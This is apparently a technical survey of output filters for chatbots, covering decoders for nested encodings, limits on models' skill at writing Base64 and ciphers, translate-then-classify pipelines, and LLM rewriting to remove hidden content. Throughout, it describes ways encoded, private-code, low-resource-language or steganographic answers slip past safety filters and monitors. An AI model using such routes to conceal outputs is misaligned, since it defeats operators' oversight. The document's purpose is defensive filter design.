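A language model could replace part of the list, since it can try to decode text without a separate program for each encoding. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models recovered 86 or 87 of 87 Base64 messages and 53 to 55 of 56 hexadecimal messages. But ordinary decoders reverse both encodings exactly and with very little computation. The case for using a language model depends on how well it reads encodings that aren't on the list, which these results don't measure.

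Some defences don't use a list of encodings. Rahman and Kim prefer to restrict where an agent can send data, which works whatever the encoding. A chat filter can't use this approach because the chatbot's answers always go to the user.

Another option is to look for signs of encoding in the activations of the model that writes the answer. For *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations during eight kinds of encoding and tested it on a ninth. The probe separated encoded from ordinary outputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1. In a related experiment on prompts for *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) found that a probe remained accurate on encodings it hadn't been trained on, while detectors that read the output got worse. They describe those results as preliminary.

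Both methods need access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have. They also address the theft of secrets, where an attempt to hide something is already a strong reason to block, whereas a content filter would still have to read the string's contents.

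## Nested encodings and the limits of the model's own skill

Decoding an answer once may reveal only another encoding. A hexadecimal decoder turns `63474675593246725a584d3d` into `cGFuY2FrZXM=`, and the filter has to run its decoders again on that result to find "pancakes".

### Decoding to a fixed point

A filter can deal with several layers by decoding until it finds nothing new. The program starts with a set that contains only the original answer and repeats these steps:

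1. Search each new text in the set for spans that look encoded.
2. Run every decoder whose pattern fits, and add the results to the set.
3. Stop if the set has not grown.

The final set is called a fixed point because another round would leave it unchanged. If S is the set and D is the list of decoders, the program stops when d(s) is already in S for every text s in S and every decoder d in D that fits s.

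With only a Base64 and a hexadecimal decoder, the example takes three rounds. In the first, the program decodes the hexadecimal string and adds `cGFuY2FrZXM=`. It also tries Base64, because the hexadecimal string fits that pattern too, but discards the result because the bytes aren't valid UTF-8. In the second round, it adds "pancakes". In the third, it tries to decode "pancakes" as Base64, gets invalid bytes again and adds nothing.

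Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, recommend this procedure for nested encodings in the product descriptions that AI shopping agents read. They describe it as a possible extension of their own scanner and did not test it. They say the program must rescan the text at every level. Rescanning matters in an output filter because decoded text can be partly plain, such as an English recipe with one ingredient still in Base64.

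Most decoders can't keep the search going forever. Decoding Base64 leaves at most three quarters of the characters, and decoding hexadecimal leaves half, so repeated decoding soon runs out of text. ROT13 and reversal keep the length the same, but running either twice gives back the original, which is already in the set. Decompression is the exception because it makes text longer. A few kilobytes of compressed data can expand to several megabytes, so the program needs a limit on the size of each result.

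### How large the search becomes

The search forms a tree, with the original answer at the root and a branch for every decoder that produces a result. If a filter has 12 decoders and all of them produce a result for every text, three levels contain 12 + 12² + 12³ = 1,884 candidates. A fourth level would add 20,736 more.

Real trees are much smaller because most decoders fit only a few texts. If an average of three decoders fit each text, three levels contain 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 candidates, or 40 with the original. Removing duplicates shrinks the trees further. Shifting letters by three places and then by five is the same as shifting them by eight, so repeated Caesar shifts never produce more than 26 versions of a text.

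CyberChef, a free tool from the British intelligence agency GCHQ for converting data between formats, includes a search of this kind called Magic. It compares the data with a pattern for each encoding, runs every decoder whose pattern fits, and repeats this on the results to a depth the user chooses. It then ranks the branches by signs of a correct decoding, such as a byte sequence that marks a known file type, valid UTF-8, low entropy, and byte frequencies close to those of a natural language. For the last test, Magic uses frequencies from Wikipedia in 38 languages, or 245 if the user asks.

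Magic also has an "intensive" mode for data that fits no pattern. It tries all 255 ways of flipping the same bits in every byte and 7 ways of rotating the bits, which adds 262 branches to each existing one. Nearly all of the about 18 million branches in three full levels would be duplicates, because any series of flips and rotations has the same effect as one rotation followed by one flip. That leaves only 8 × 256 = 2,048 distinct versions, including the original.

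An output filter can't simply copy CyberChef's Magic operation. An analyst can choose the result that makes sense from Magic's ranked list, but a filter has to choose by itself. CyberChef's example Base64 pattern also has to match the whole text, so a filter would first have to extract the encoded span, and do so again at every level of encoding.

### Which branches to drop

A correct intermediate result often doesn't look like language, so dropping branches that look implausible, the easiest way to shrink the tree, can remove the right one. In the example, the hexadecimal string has an entropy of 3.16 bits per character, the Base64 string inside it has 3.42, and "pancakes" has 2.75. Decoding the hexadecimal correctly therefore raises the entropy, and a program that kept only branches with falling entropy, or only readable English, would drop the branch that leads to "pancakes".

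Keeping only one result per round can end the search in a similar way. If the program replaces the hexadecimal string with its Base64 decoding, it is left with 18 bytes that fit no other pattern. The program can avoid both errors by keeping every branch that is readable or fits another encoding's pattern.

Only the original output and the readable results need to go to the classifier. An unreadable intermediate result such as `cGFuY2FrZXM=` can skip classification, but it has to stay in the search because it may contain another layer of encoding.

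Limits on depth and size are cruder, but they guarantee that the program finishes. A depth limit probably misses little when the model has to do the encoding itself. Each hexadecimal layer doubles the length, so a 1,000-character recipe becomes 8,000 characters after three layers. After the first layer, the model also has to encode a string that looks random, which is harder than encoding English.

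The model's mistakes can also end the search. If it leaves out one hexadecimal digit, every pair after the gap is wrong, which ruins the rest of the inner Base64 string. Unless the user notices and repairs the gap, they lose that part of the recipe as well.

### How false alarms add up

Every candidate that reaches the classifier is another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless texts and checks n candidates independently, the chance that it flags at least one is:

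1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per candidate, checking 40 candidates gives a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 3.9%, for the whole answer. Checking all 1,884 candidates raises it to 85%. To keep the rate for the whole answer at 0.1% with 40 candidates, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 candidate in 40,000.

Versions of the same answer aren't independent, so 3.9% is only a rough estimate. If the classifier tends to make the same mistake on every version, the total could be as low as 0.1%. Failed decodings should also add few false alarms if the guard rarely flags unreadable text, as was true of the two guards Zhang and colleagues tested.

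Other filters can react to harmless encoded text. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a harmless greeting in ROT13, and the model's safety filter paused the chat. He quotes Anthropic's help page, which warns that Base64 strings and hexadecimal sequences can trigger such filters. A filter like that could block many harmless answers if it were given dozens of half-decoded candidates.

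Louck and colleagues prove that when a filter combines several checks by taking the most severe verdict, adding a check never turns a block into a pass. The same is true of adding decoded candidates, as long as the filter classifies each one separately. But an extra candidate also can't remove a false alarm, so the false alarm rate can only stay the same or rise. If the filter instead joins all the versions into one text, the guarantee no longer holds, because the added nonsense might keep the classifier from detecting the harmful content.

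The measured false alarm rate depends heavily on the test data. When Louck and colleagues added a check to their scanner, the rate stayed at 0%, but they found a rate of 12% on a separate set of 50 deliberately varied harmless texts.

### The argument from limited skill

No list of decoders can cover every possible encoding, because anyone can invent a new one. The case for using a list anyway depends on what language models can write:

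- A model gives useful answers only in transformations that it handles well.
- Those transformations are few and public.
- Therefore, a finite set of decoders is enough.

If both premises are true, an encoding that the filter can't decode is not a problem, because the model can't write a useful answer in it either. This argument applies to answers that the model encodes by itself. A model that can run code can call a program to encode text without mistakes, including with strong encryption, so its own skill no longer limits it. However, the plain text usually passes through the tool call first, so the operator can check it there.

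### What concealment costs the model

Cunningham and colleagues provide the best evidence for the first premise. They found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% when it disguised its answers with one method and to 49% with the other.

The drop is larger than it looks because each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model normally scores 49.2 points above guessing. It kept 7.3 of those points (about 15%) with one method and 24 (about half) with the other. An operator who tested only the more damaging method might have concluded that concealed answers were nearly worthless.

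The team considers this spread worrying because it suggests that people could find methods that reduce the model's performance even less. That seems right, and two methods are far too few to show how small the loss can get. Both methods also required the model to piece together the request and disguise its answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from each task.

The skill needed for a useful answer also depends on its content. A model that loses half its advantage on hard science questions may still write a good pancake recipe, because the recipe is easy. The argument from limited skill is therefore more convincing for long technical answers, where one wrong step can make the rest useless.

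Encodings that are equally easy for a program to reverse differ greatly in how much they reduce a model's performance. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which GPT-4 had to work with encoded material. With Atbash, which replaces "a" with "z", "b" with "y" and so on, GPT-4 solved only 3.5% of the problems in a mathematics test and scored 1.6 on BLEU, a translation measure that runs from 0 to 100. It did far better with a Caesar cipher. These tests measured how well the model read encoded text, so the effect of writing in Atbash could be different.

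### How accurately models write Base64

*Base64Bench*, a benchmark that a researcher posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, tests how well models encode and decode 1,700 texts without tools or written reasoning. The texts range from common words to long random keys.

| Model | Perfect results | Results at least 95% similar to the correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.9% | 91.6% |
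| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.7% | 89.7% |

GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, came next with 65.8% perfect results. The last column is more relevant for an output filter, because a recipe with a few misprints still works unless they fall in the quantities, whereas one wrong character makes a password useless.

A language model used as a decoder may hide errors in the encoded text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, one model still returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases after researchers changed one character of the encoded message.

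All but the smallest models encoded common words and technical phrases well or perfectly, but random text was much harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded strings of about 130 random characters perfectly 42% of the time, and no model succeeded with random strings of about 1,700 characters or more. This suggests that nesting is hard for a model without tools, because the second layer has to encode text that looks random. The recipe line about whisking flour, eggs and milk is 108 characters long in Base64, so encoding it again would be almost as hard as encoding a random 130-character string. A full recipe would be harder still.

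### Whether newer models lose less

There is some evidence that larger models lose less, but much less that newer ones do. In *Base64Bench*, models with about 8 billion parameters were almost useless, and success began at about 17 billion. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly outperformed its successor, Sonnet 4. The benchmark leaves out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task or triggered safety classifiers too often. Its author suspects they would have scored highest.

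Studies of ciphers are hard to compare across years because they set different tasks. *CipherBank* (2025) tested how well models decrypt substitution ciphers, ciphers that rearrange letters, and custom mixtures of methods. The best score was only 45.14, and scores differed widely between ordinary chat models and models trained to reason step by step. The models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have replaced. A year later, Sweigart found that models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google could all read his ROT13 greeting. But the greeting was one short sentence in a very common encoding, and all three models replied in English.

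None of these results measures how the loss in answer quality from encoding has changed between model generations. An operator could measure this by giving an old and a new model the same questions and comparing each model's plain answers with its encoded ones. But even if both models lost the same amount of quality, the new one could still write better encoded answers because its plain answers were better to begin with.

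### Answering first and encoding afterwards

A model may lose much less of its skill if it works out the answer in plain language and encodes it at the end. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and many services hide some or all of that working from the user. Such a model could draft the answer in English in its working. It would then only need to convert the draft to Base64, which is easier than reasoning in Base64.

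Some experiments suggest that thinking in an encoding is hard for models. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that four open-weight models failed to produce legible text when prompted to reason in ROT13, even when asked for the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it, but the researchers needed an open-weight model, so they had to fine-tune one. Because fine-tuning can change a model's skill, an operator who lets customers fine-tune a model should test it again afterwards.

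The LessWrong post *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* offers a possible explanation. Its best guess is that putting reasoning into an unusual form competes with solving the problem, and that this competition is stronger when the form is less familiar. The post notes that this agrees with a finding by Guo and colleagues that models struggle to reason in ciphered language. If this is right, a model that solves the problem before encoding the answer should avoid most of the competition.

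Sweigart's test shows part of such a process. In its visible reasoning, DeepSeek decoded the greeting letter by letter, discussed it in English and drafted an English reply. The final reply was also in English, so the test doesn't show how well the model would have encoded it.

The GPQA Diamond results don't settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4 to reason through each question before choosing an answer, but they don't say whether it could do this in hidden reasoning. If it had to disguise its working as well as its answer, the reported losses probably overstate what a model would lose if it could reason in plain text. *Base64Bench* may give a better idea of how much accuracy models lose in copying, which seems to be a little for short English passages and a lot for long random ones.

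If a model writes its working in plain language before encoding its answer, an operator who runs the model can run the filter on both the working and the encoded answer. A company that rents the model may be unable to do this, because the provider may not supply the full working. Sweigart thought that the working shown by OpenAI's model had been cut short and that Gemini's had been edited.

### Whether the list is short and public

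Models probably write common public encodings best. Hartmann's 2024 blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that they learn Base64 because many web pages contain it and knowing the rule helps them predict the text. An encoding that rarely appears online would give them much less practice. In Rahman and Kim's check of six forms, GPT-4o wrote all of them correctly except Base32, which fits this explanation.

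Models also do badly in programming languages with scarce training data, scoring only 0–11%, compared with 85–95% on standard coding tests, according to *EsoLang-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark. Adding worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference. If the same is true of encodings, a user can't easily teach a model an unfamiliar one during a conversation. But writing a program is much harder than replacing letters by a fixed rule, so the comparison may exaggerate how hard an encoding is to teach.

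Even the encodings on a short list have variants. CyberChef uses several patterns for Base64 alone. A model might be able to switch between variants with little loss, while a decoder written for only one would fail on the others. Operators can add the public variants, but Base64 then needs several entries on the list.

They can also test the argument on their own model by asking for harmless answers of realistic length in each encoding, decoding them and measuring how much useful content survives. This test covers only the encodings someone thinks to try.

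The second premise fails for transformations that use ordinary language. Models write well in many human languages, and no short program can translate them all into English the way one can decode Base64. Models can also use a private code in which "umbrella" means "pancake". Cunningham and colleagues report that models have followed such substitutions, but neither method in their accuracy test used a code that a reader needs to see the request to understand. The 32.3% and 49% therefore don't measure how much a private code lowers quality. It may lower it very little, because the model is still writing ordinary English sentences and only has to replace a few nouns. Adding more public decoders doesn't help, because the possible word lists are practically unlimited and a user's list need not be published anywhere.

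## Translating outputs into English before classification

A pancake recipe in Zulu contains no encoding to detect, and no short program can translate it into English. An operator can machine-translate the recipe and pass the translation to an English classifier, or use a classifier trained in many languages to read the Zulu directly.

### The translation chain and its rival

A translating filter has three stages:

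1. A language identifier determines the language of the answer. English answers skip the next stage.
2. A translation model turns the answer into English.
3. An English harm classifier labels the translation.

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) translate text from 132 languages into English before classifying it. Their translator is mBART-50, an open model that could already translate about 50 languages into English. They suspected that its training data contained little harmful text, so they trained it further on answers to harmful prompts in all 132 languages. The classifier has 3 billion parameters and writes a short assessment before giving its label. DecipherGuard, from Yang and colleagues, also translates non-English prompts into English, but they tested this only with Zulu.

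The chain needs labelled harmful examples only in English, where they are most plentiful. If the cooking company bans waffle recipes too, it has to update only the English classifier.

A multilingual classifier avoids the errors of the first two stages, but it needs training examples in many languages. Developers often get these by translating English examples, so this approach also depends on translation. However, they translate before deployment and have time to check the results. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a multilingual classifier on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots.

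### Detection as a product of the stages

The chain catches a forbidden answer if every stage works. Let L mean that the identifier names the right language, T that the translation keeps the forbidden content, and C that the classifier flags it. The detection rate is then:

P(L) × P(T given L) × P(C given L and T)

Suppose the language identifier is right for 95% of foreign-language pancake recipes, 90% of those are still recognizable as pancake recipes after translation, and the classifier flags 90% of the recognizable translations. Together, the three steps catch about 77% of the foreign-language recipes (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). If the classifier handles translated and original English equally well, it catches 90% of recipes written in English.

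The product slightly understates detection because it leaves out recipes that the classifier flags even though an earlier stage failed. In this example, 14.5% of the recipes fail at one of the first two stages. If the classifier flags 30% of those anyway, perhaps because the word "pancake" remained in the text, the total detection rate rises to about 81%.

An operator can also use the formula to compare the chain with a multilingual guard. For the chain to match a guard that catches 80% of the recipes directly, the translator in this example would have to preserve 0.80 / (0.95 × 0.90), or about 94%, of the recipes it receives, ignoring lucky catches.

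### Toxic comments in 17 languages

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares the two approaches on posts and comments that people wrote online. Researchers from Meta, University College London and the University of the Basque Country collected ten public datasets in 17 languages, all labeled by human annotators. They tested eight toxicity classifiers and four translators: GPT-4o, two small open language models and NLLB, a model built for translation. They measured performance by AUC, also called AUROC.

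Translating first gave the higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifiers were trained on other kinds of data. The researchers used the best combination for each language, which favoured translation because it offered more combinations to choose from. Translation still had the higher AUC in 12 languages when both approaches used the same classifier.

The result was closer when a direct classifier was trained on text from the same source as the test comments, with translation winning in only three of seven languages. A company with plenty of labelled text in a language may therefore do better by training a classifier for that language, while one without such data has good reason to try translation first.

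It is unclear how well this applies to model outputs. A chatbot's tidy prose should be easier to translate than comments, which are full of slang and misspellings. But an answer may be forbidden because of a procedure spread over several paragraphs, while one word can make a comment toxic.

### Tests on model outputs

Upadhayay and Behzadan tested X-Guard on 500 English answers from a language model without refusal training. They labelled the answers by a vote of several other models and translated them into 132 languages. X-Guard labelled 97.2% of the English answers correctly, but only 70.4% across the 132 languages. Calling every answer unsafe would have scored about 55%.

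The block rate on harmful answers fell from 96% in English to 65% in the other languages, and the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 23%.

These four figures give a rough estimate of how much the first two stages lose. If each answer either comes through intact or loses all information about whether it is harmful, and the classifier flags the lost answers at one fixed rate, then the gap between the block rate and the false alarm rate is proportional to the share that comes through intact. The gap fell from 95 points to 42, so that share is about 44%. Real translations can be partly right, so this is only a guide, but it is far below the 85.5% in the invented example.

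Upadhayay and Behzadan also compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3, which classifies text without translating it first, in the seven languages besides English that Llama Guard officially supports. The table sorts the languages by Llama Guard's accuracy.

| Language | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | X-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72.8% | 85.0% |
| Thai | 75.0% | 81.0% |
| German | 79.0% | 82.8% |
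| Portuguese | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| Italian | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 70.8% |
| French | 87.2% | 70.4% |

X-Guard scored higher than Llama Guard in the four languages where Llama Guard did worst, and lower in the other three. Llama Guard's average was slightly higher, at 79.3% compared with 77.8% for X-Guard. X-Guard's low scores in French and Spanish are surprising because training text in both languages is easy to find. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, so a better translator might change the result considerably.

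PolyGuard's test set, PolyGuardPrompts, contains about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages. Kumar and colleagues used it to compare their guard with other classifiers, but not with a translation chain. The guards read each answer together with its prompt. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Guard | Harmful prompts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 87.1 | 74.1 |
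| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 83.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| DuoGuard | 62.6 | 38.0 |

Every guard did worse on answers than on prompts, so prompt scores are a poor guide to how well a guard filters outputs. *PGuard* (2026) reports the same gap, with the best scores on this test being 86.9 for prompts and 79.3 for answers.

Newer multilingual guards do better on answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports a score of 83.1 for a guard with only 0.8 billion parameters, and 78.1 for the best competitor. That guard had an advantage because it was trained on PolyGuard's own data, which resembles the test set. *SingGuard* (2026) reports 72.0 for Llama Guard 3 on the same answers, about six points more than Kumar and colleagues found, so small differences between papers mean little.

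*SingGuard* also shows that a classifier can have high accuracy and still miss many harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 labelled 92% of the answers correctly, and 96% of its flags were right, but it caught only 57% of the harmful answers. Its accuracy was high because most answers in the set were harmless.

Most of these test sets consist of English examples translated by machine. *AprielGuard* (2025) used the same method for eight languages because good multilingual benchmarks are scarce. Translated test sets contain little native slang and few locally specific harms, and their English-like sentences may be easy to translate back. They probably inflate scores for both approaches, perhaps more for translating before classifying. *Translate, then Detect* avoids this problem by using only text that people wrote in each language.

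Very high scores for filters that translate text before classifying it also need checking. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports detection rates above 96% on prompts in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, and credits its translation layer. But the paper reports 24,144 of 24,145 prompts as correctly classified, which implies one error, and lists eight. It also tests only widely used languages.

### Whether translation is weakest where classifiers are weakest

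*Translate, then Detect* measures language resources using a large web collection, which has about 605 million documents in Russian and 280,000 in Amharic. Translators and classifiers both learn from such text, so both should be worse in Amharic. An operator needs to know which gets worse faster as text becomes scarcer.

Whether translating outputs into English first improves classification depends on the classifier. Compared with using a small classifier that covers 102 languages, translating first helped more in languages with more text and better translations, so it helped least in the languages that needed it most. According to the paper, translation could widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, even if it improves the average.

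The pattern was different when Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, acted as the judge. It was more accurate in six of seven low-resource languages when it translated a comment before judging it than when it judged the original. Since the same model did both jobs, its direct judgments apparently didn't make full use of its ability to translate these languages. The small English classifier did even better with Llama's translations, outperforming the Llama judge in six of the seven languages.

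X-Guard's translator averaged 39.7 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, for languages that the original mBART-50 covered, but only 19.1 for those that Upadhayay and Behzadan added. They suspect that using one small model for 132 languages lowered translation quality in all of them, and suggest separate translators for particular languages.

Direct classifiers can also improve with training for particular languages. *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard for Indian languages, reports an average F1 of 0.88 on answers, close to its English score. Its developers ran the test themselves, but the result suggests that when a general guard does poorly in a language, a classifier trained for that language could do better.

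### Misidentified languages, mixed text and romanized spelling

The effect of a wrong language label depends on which languages the identifier confuses. If it labels a Zulu recipe as English, the recipe goes to the English classifier untranslated. If it labels Nepali as Hindi, the translator may still get much of the text right because the two languages share a script and many words.

NLLB and some other translation models need the source language as an input, so a wrong language label affects the translation. A general language model can translate without being told the source language, which removes the separate language identification step, but it can still mistake one language for another.

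Language identifiers are more likely to make mistakes on romanized text, which is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script. For example, "anda" is romanized Hindi for "egg" but means "you" in Indonesian. An identifier that recognizes Hindi only in Devanagari, its usual script, might label a romanized Hindi pancake recipe as Indonesian, and the translation would then have "you" where it should have "egg".

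Multilingual classifiers have trouble with romanized text too. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on public test suites of harmful and harmless messages in eleven languages. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanized Hindi.

Training data may be part of the reason. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) instructed its translation system to write Hindi only in Devanagari, which leaves romanized Hindi out of that part of the training data. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) similarly notes that earlier work on multilingual guards doesn't directly study romanized Bangla, regional varieties of Bangla, or its mixtures with English.

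Mixed-language text has no single correct language label. A filter can identify the language of each sentence and translate it separately, and X-Guard does something similar when it detects several languages in a prompt. On 100 prompts that mixed five languages, half of them harmful, X-Guard was 83% accurate and Llama Guard 3 was 62% accurate, but X-Guard's designers had planned for the layout of those prompts. Splitting text into sentences doesn't solve the problem when the language changes within a sentence, as it often does when bilingual people write.

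Dialects can cause mistranslations even if the identifier gets the language right. In most of Germany, a "Pfannkuchen" is a pancake, but in Berlin it is a jam doughnut, and Berliners call a pancake an "Eierkuchen". A translator that follows standard German would turn a Berlin doughnut recipe into a pancake recipe. It might also translate "Eierkuchen" literally as "egg cake", which a pancake filter could miss.

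### Harm lost or added in translation

A translator can lose forbidden content by choosing a milder word, dropping a phrase or refusing to translate. Refusals are common enough in safety-trained language models that *Translate, then Detect* measures them separately. They are dangerous in an automated pipeline because the English classifier may receive "I can't translate this", label it harmless and let the original answer through.

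Training Llama 3.1 8B further on translation examples reduced refusals in every language, though fewer refusals don't guarantee good translations. Human annotators checked a sample of texts that the original model appeared to have refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. The retrained model improved toxicity detection in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of data, but lowered it in some low-resource languages.

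Another option is a translation service that doesn't refuse. *CultureGuard* (2025), which describes a multilingual guard, uses Google Translate partly for this reason. The paper treats a changed safety label as the most serious translation error in its training data, and checks for it by translating each example back into English and comparing the safety label of the result with that of the original.

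An output filter can't make this comparison on live traffic because it has no English original, but an operator can run it in advance with labelled English answers and count how many labels change in each language. This test involves two translations, one out of English and one back, so it may overstate the loss from the filter's single translation.

To check PolyGuard's translations, Kumar and colleagues had three annotators label each of 50 texts per language, both in English and in translation. The majority labels for the two versions agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is encouraging for widely used languages, but individual annotators agreed with one another much less, at 0.46, and the translations were from English rather than into it.

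Translation can also add harm, by using an insult where the original had a neutral word or, in the Berlin case, by adding pancakes. X-Guard's false alarm rate gives a rough idea of how large this problem could be. The rate rose from 1% on 500 answers in English to 23% on the same answers in translation, so the increase must come from the stages before the classifier. The figures don't show whether the translator added harmful words or produced garbled text that the classifier flagged. The results in *Translate, then Detect* can't separate harm lost in translation from harm added by it, because AUC combines missed harm and false alarms.

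Some of these losses could be avoided by running a multilingual guard on the original text as well as an English classifier on the translation. If translation followed by classification catches 77% of harmful answers and the guard catches 80%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.23 × 0.20, or about 95%. In a low-resource language, the two probably miss many of the same answers, so the gain would be smaller. Each check also adds its own false alarms.

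### What happened to refusals after 2023

Much of the concern about low-resource languages began with studies of models' refusals rather than of filters. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised their success rate in getting past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Sabadin and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Deng and others in which prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to lead to harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to get around the safeguards.

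Later results are more varied. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 model configurations, ten languages and 1.9 million responses. In 22 of the configurations, the model was more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that translation alone is no longer an effective way to get harmful prompts past models' safeguards.

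Models' safety still varies between English and other languages, but whether English is safer now depends on the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that safety in English doesn't predict safety in other languages, and that the Llama model in its tests failed most often in English. Mistranslated test prompts complicate such comparisons, because a harmless answer to a garbled version of a harmful request isn't evidence of how well the model's safety training works. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that severe mistranslations explained some of its most extreme results.

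Better refusals leave fewer harmful answers for the output filter to catch, but they don't make its classifier more accurate on Zulu text. The 2023 figure and later ones therefore can't replace a test of the filter itself.

### Unequal errors and delays

Translation and classification errors mainly affect people who don't write in standard English. If X-Guard's results held in a real product, users of other languages would get far more false alarms and less protection from harmful answers than English users.

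In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) measured similar effects in guards that approve or block an AI agent's actions. They translated only the user's request, leaving the rest in English. When the request was in Amharic rather than English, one guard with 30 billion parameters blocked 5.0 percentage points more harmless actions, and one with 9 billion missed 7.4 points more attacks. The strongest models barely changed, but one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts with the request removed, so its stability doesn't show that it could read Amharic.

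Much of the extra disagreement occurred where the agent's notes repeated the request in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that the guards reacted to the mismatch between languages. An exchange classifier might react similarly if it sees an Amharic request with an answer translated into English. If so, the operator should translate both.

Sabadin and colleagues warn against judging fairness by false alarms alone. A classifier that can't process a language may flag almost nothing in it, so its false alarm rate is low but it misses most harmful content. They found one system whose false alarm and miss rates were both highest in the same language. An operator therefore needs to measure both rates in every language the product supports.

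Setting a separate threshold for each language is only a partial remedy. It can correct for a classifier that scores all Thai text too high, for example. But if harmful and harmless texts in a language get nearly the same scores, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the harmful ones will also flag about 90% of the harmless ones.

Translation also doesn't help speakers of English dialects, because their text skips the translation stage. Sabadin and colleagues cite work by Sap and others in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Human annotators were less likely to label these tweets offensive when they knew the writer's probable dialect, which suggests that some of the bias came from the training labels.

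The chain also makes some users wait longer. *HaloGuard 2.0* can check an answer as the model writes it, taking 0.37 milliseconds per token on one high-end chip handling 64 answers at once. A translator usually needs at least a full clause, since a German sentence can end with its main verb or with "nicht" ("not"). A German user would therefore receive the answer in delayed blocks, while an English answer would skip translation. If the operator uses an outside translation service, that company also receives the conversations of non-English speakers.

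## Rewriting outputs with a language model

A language model can restore some text that fixed rules can't, such as a recipe with scrambled syllables, because it can use the context to guess what the writer meant. An operator can have the model rewrite a copy of the answer for the harm classifier to read, then deliver or block the original. This rewrite has to recover any hidden meaning. The operator can instead deliver only the rewritten answer, in which case the rewrite has to keep the visible meaning and remove anything hidden in the original wording.

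### What each use has to achieve

A measure from research on steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, makes the difference clearer. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare a receiver who knows how to decode a text with an equally capable reader who doesn't. Each reader's usable information, I, is how much better they do at some task with the text than without it. The steganographic gap is the difference:

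gap = I(receiver) − I(other reader)

Suppose the task is a quiz about making pancakes, and reading the recipe raises anyone's score by 50 points. A cooking assistant has written its recipe in a form that only the user can decode.

| What the operator does | User's gain | Other reader's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Makes a readable copy for the classifier | 50 | 50 | 0 |
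| Destroys the hidden recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both uses close the gap, but the first still lets the user get the recipe unless the filter classifies the rewritten copy and blocks the original if the copy is harmful. The second protects the operator even if nobody learns what the text contained.

The second use works only if the hidden content depends on the exact wording. A pancake recipe in plain English is still a pancake recipe after a paraphrase. The same is true if the recipe calls pancakes "umbrellas" and the paraphrase changes the word to "brollies", because the user will understand either word.

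### Restoring disguised Korean

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, tested how well models do the first job. They studied disguised Korean text on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com and derived rules that swap similar sounds or shapes, mix scripts, reorder syllables or insert symbols. "Krazy kat" and "fnuny sentnece" are rough English equivalents. To build their dataset, KOTOX, they applied two to four kinds of disguise to each sentence.

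The table shows how closely each model's restoration matched the original sentence. The scores use chrF, which compares short runs of characters on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | No examples | Five examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 36.3 |
| Bllossom | 14.1 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8 | 52.6 | Not tested |

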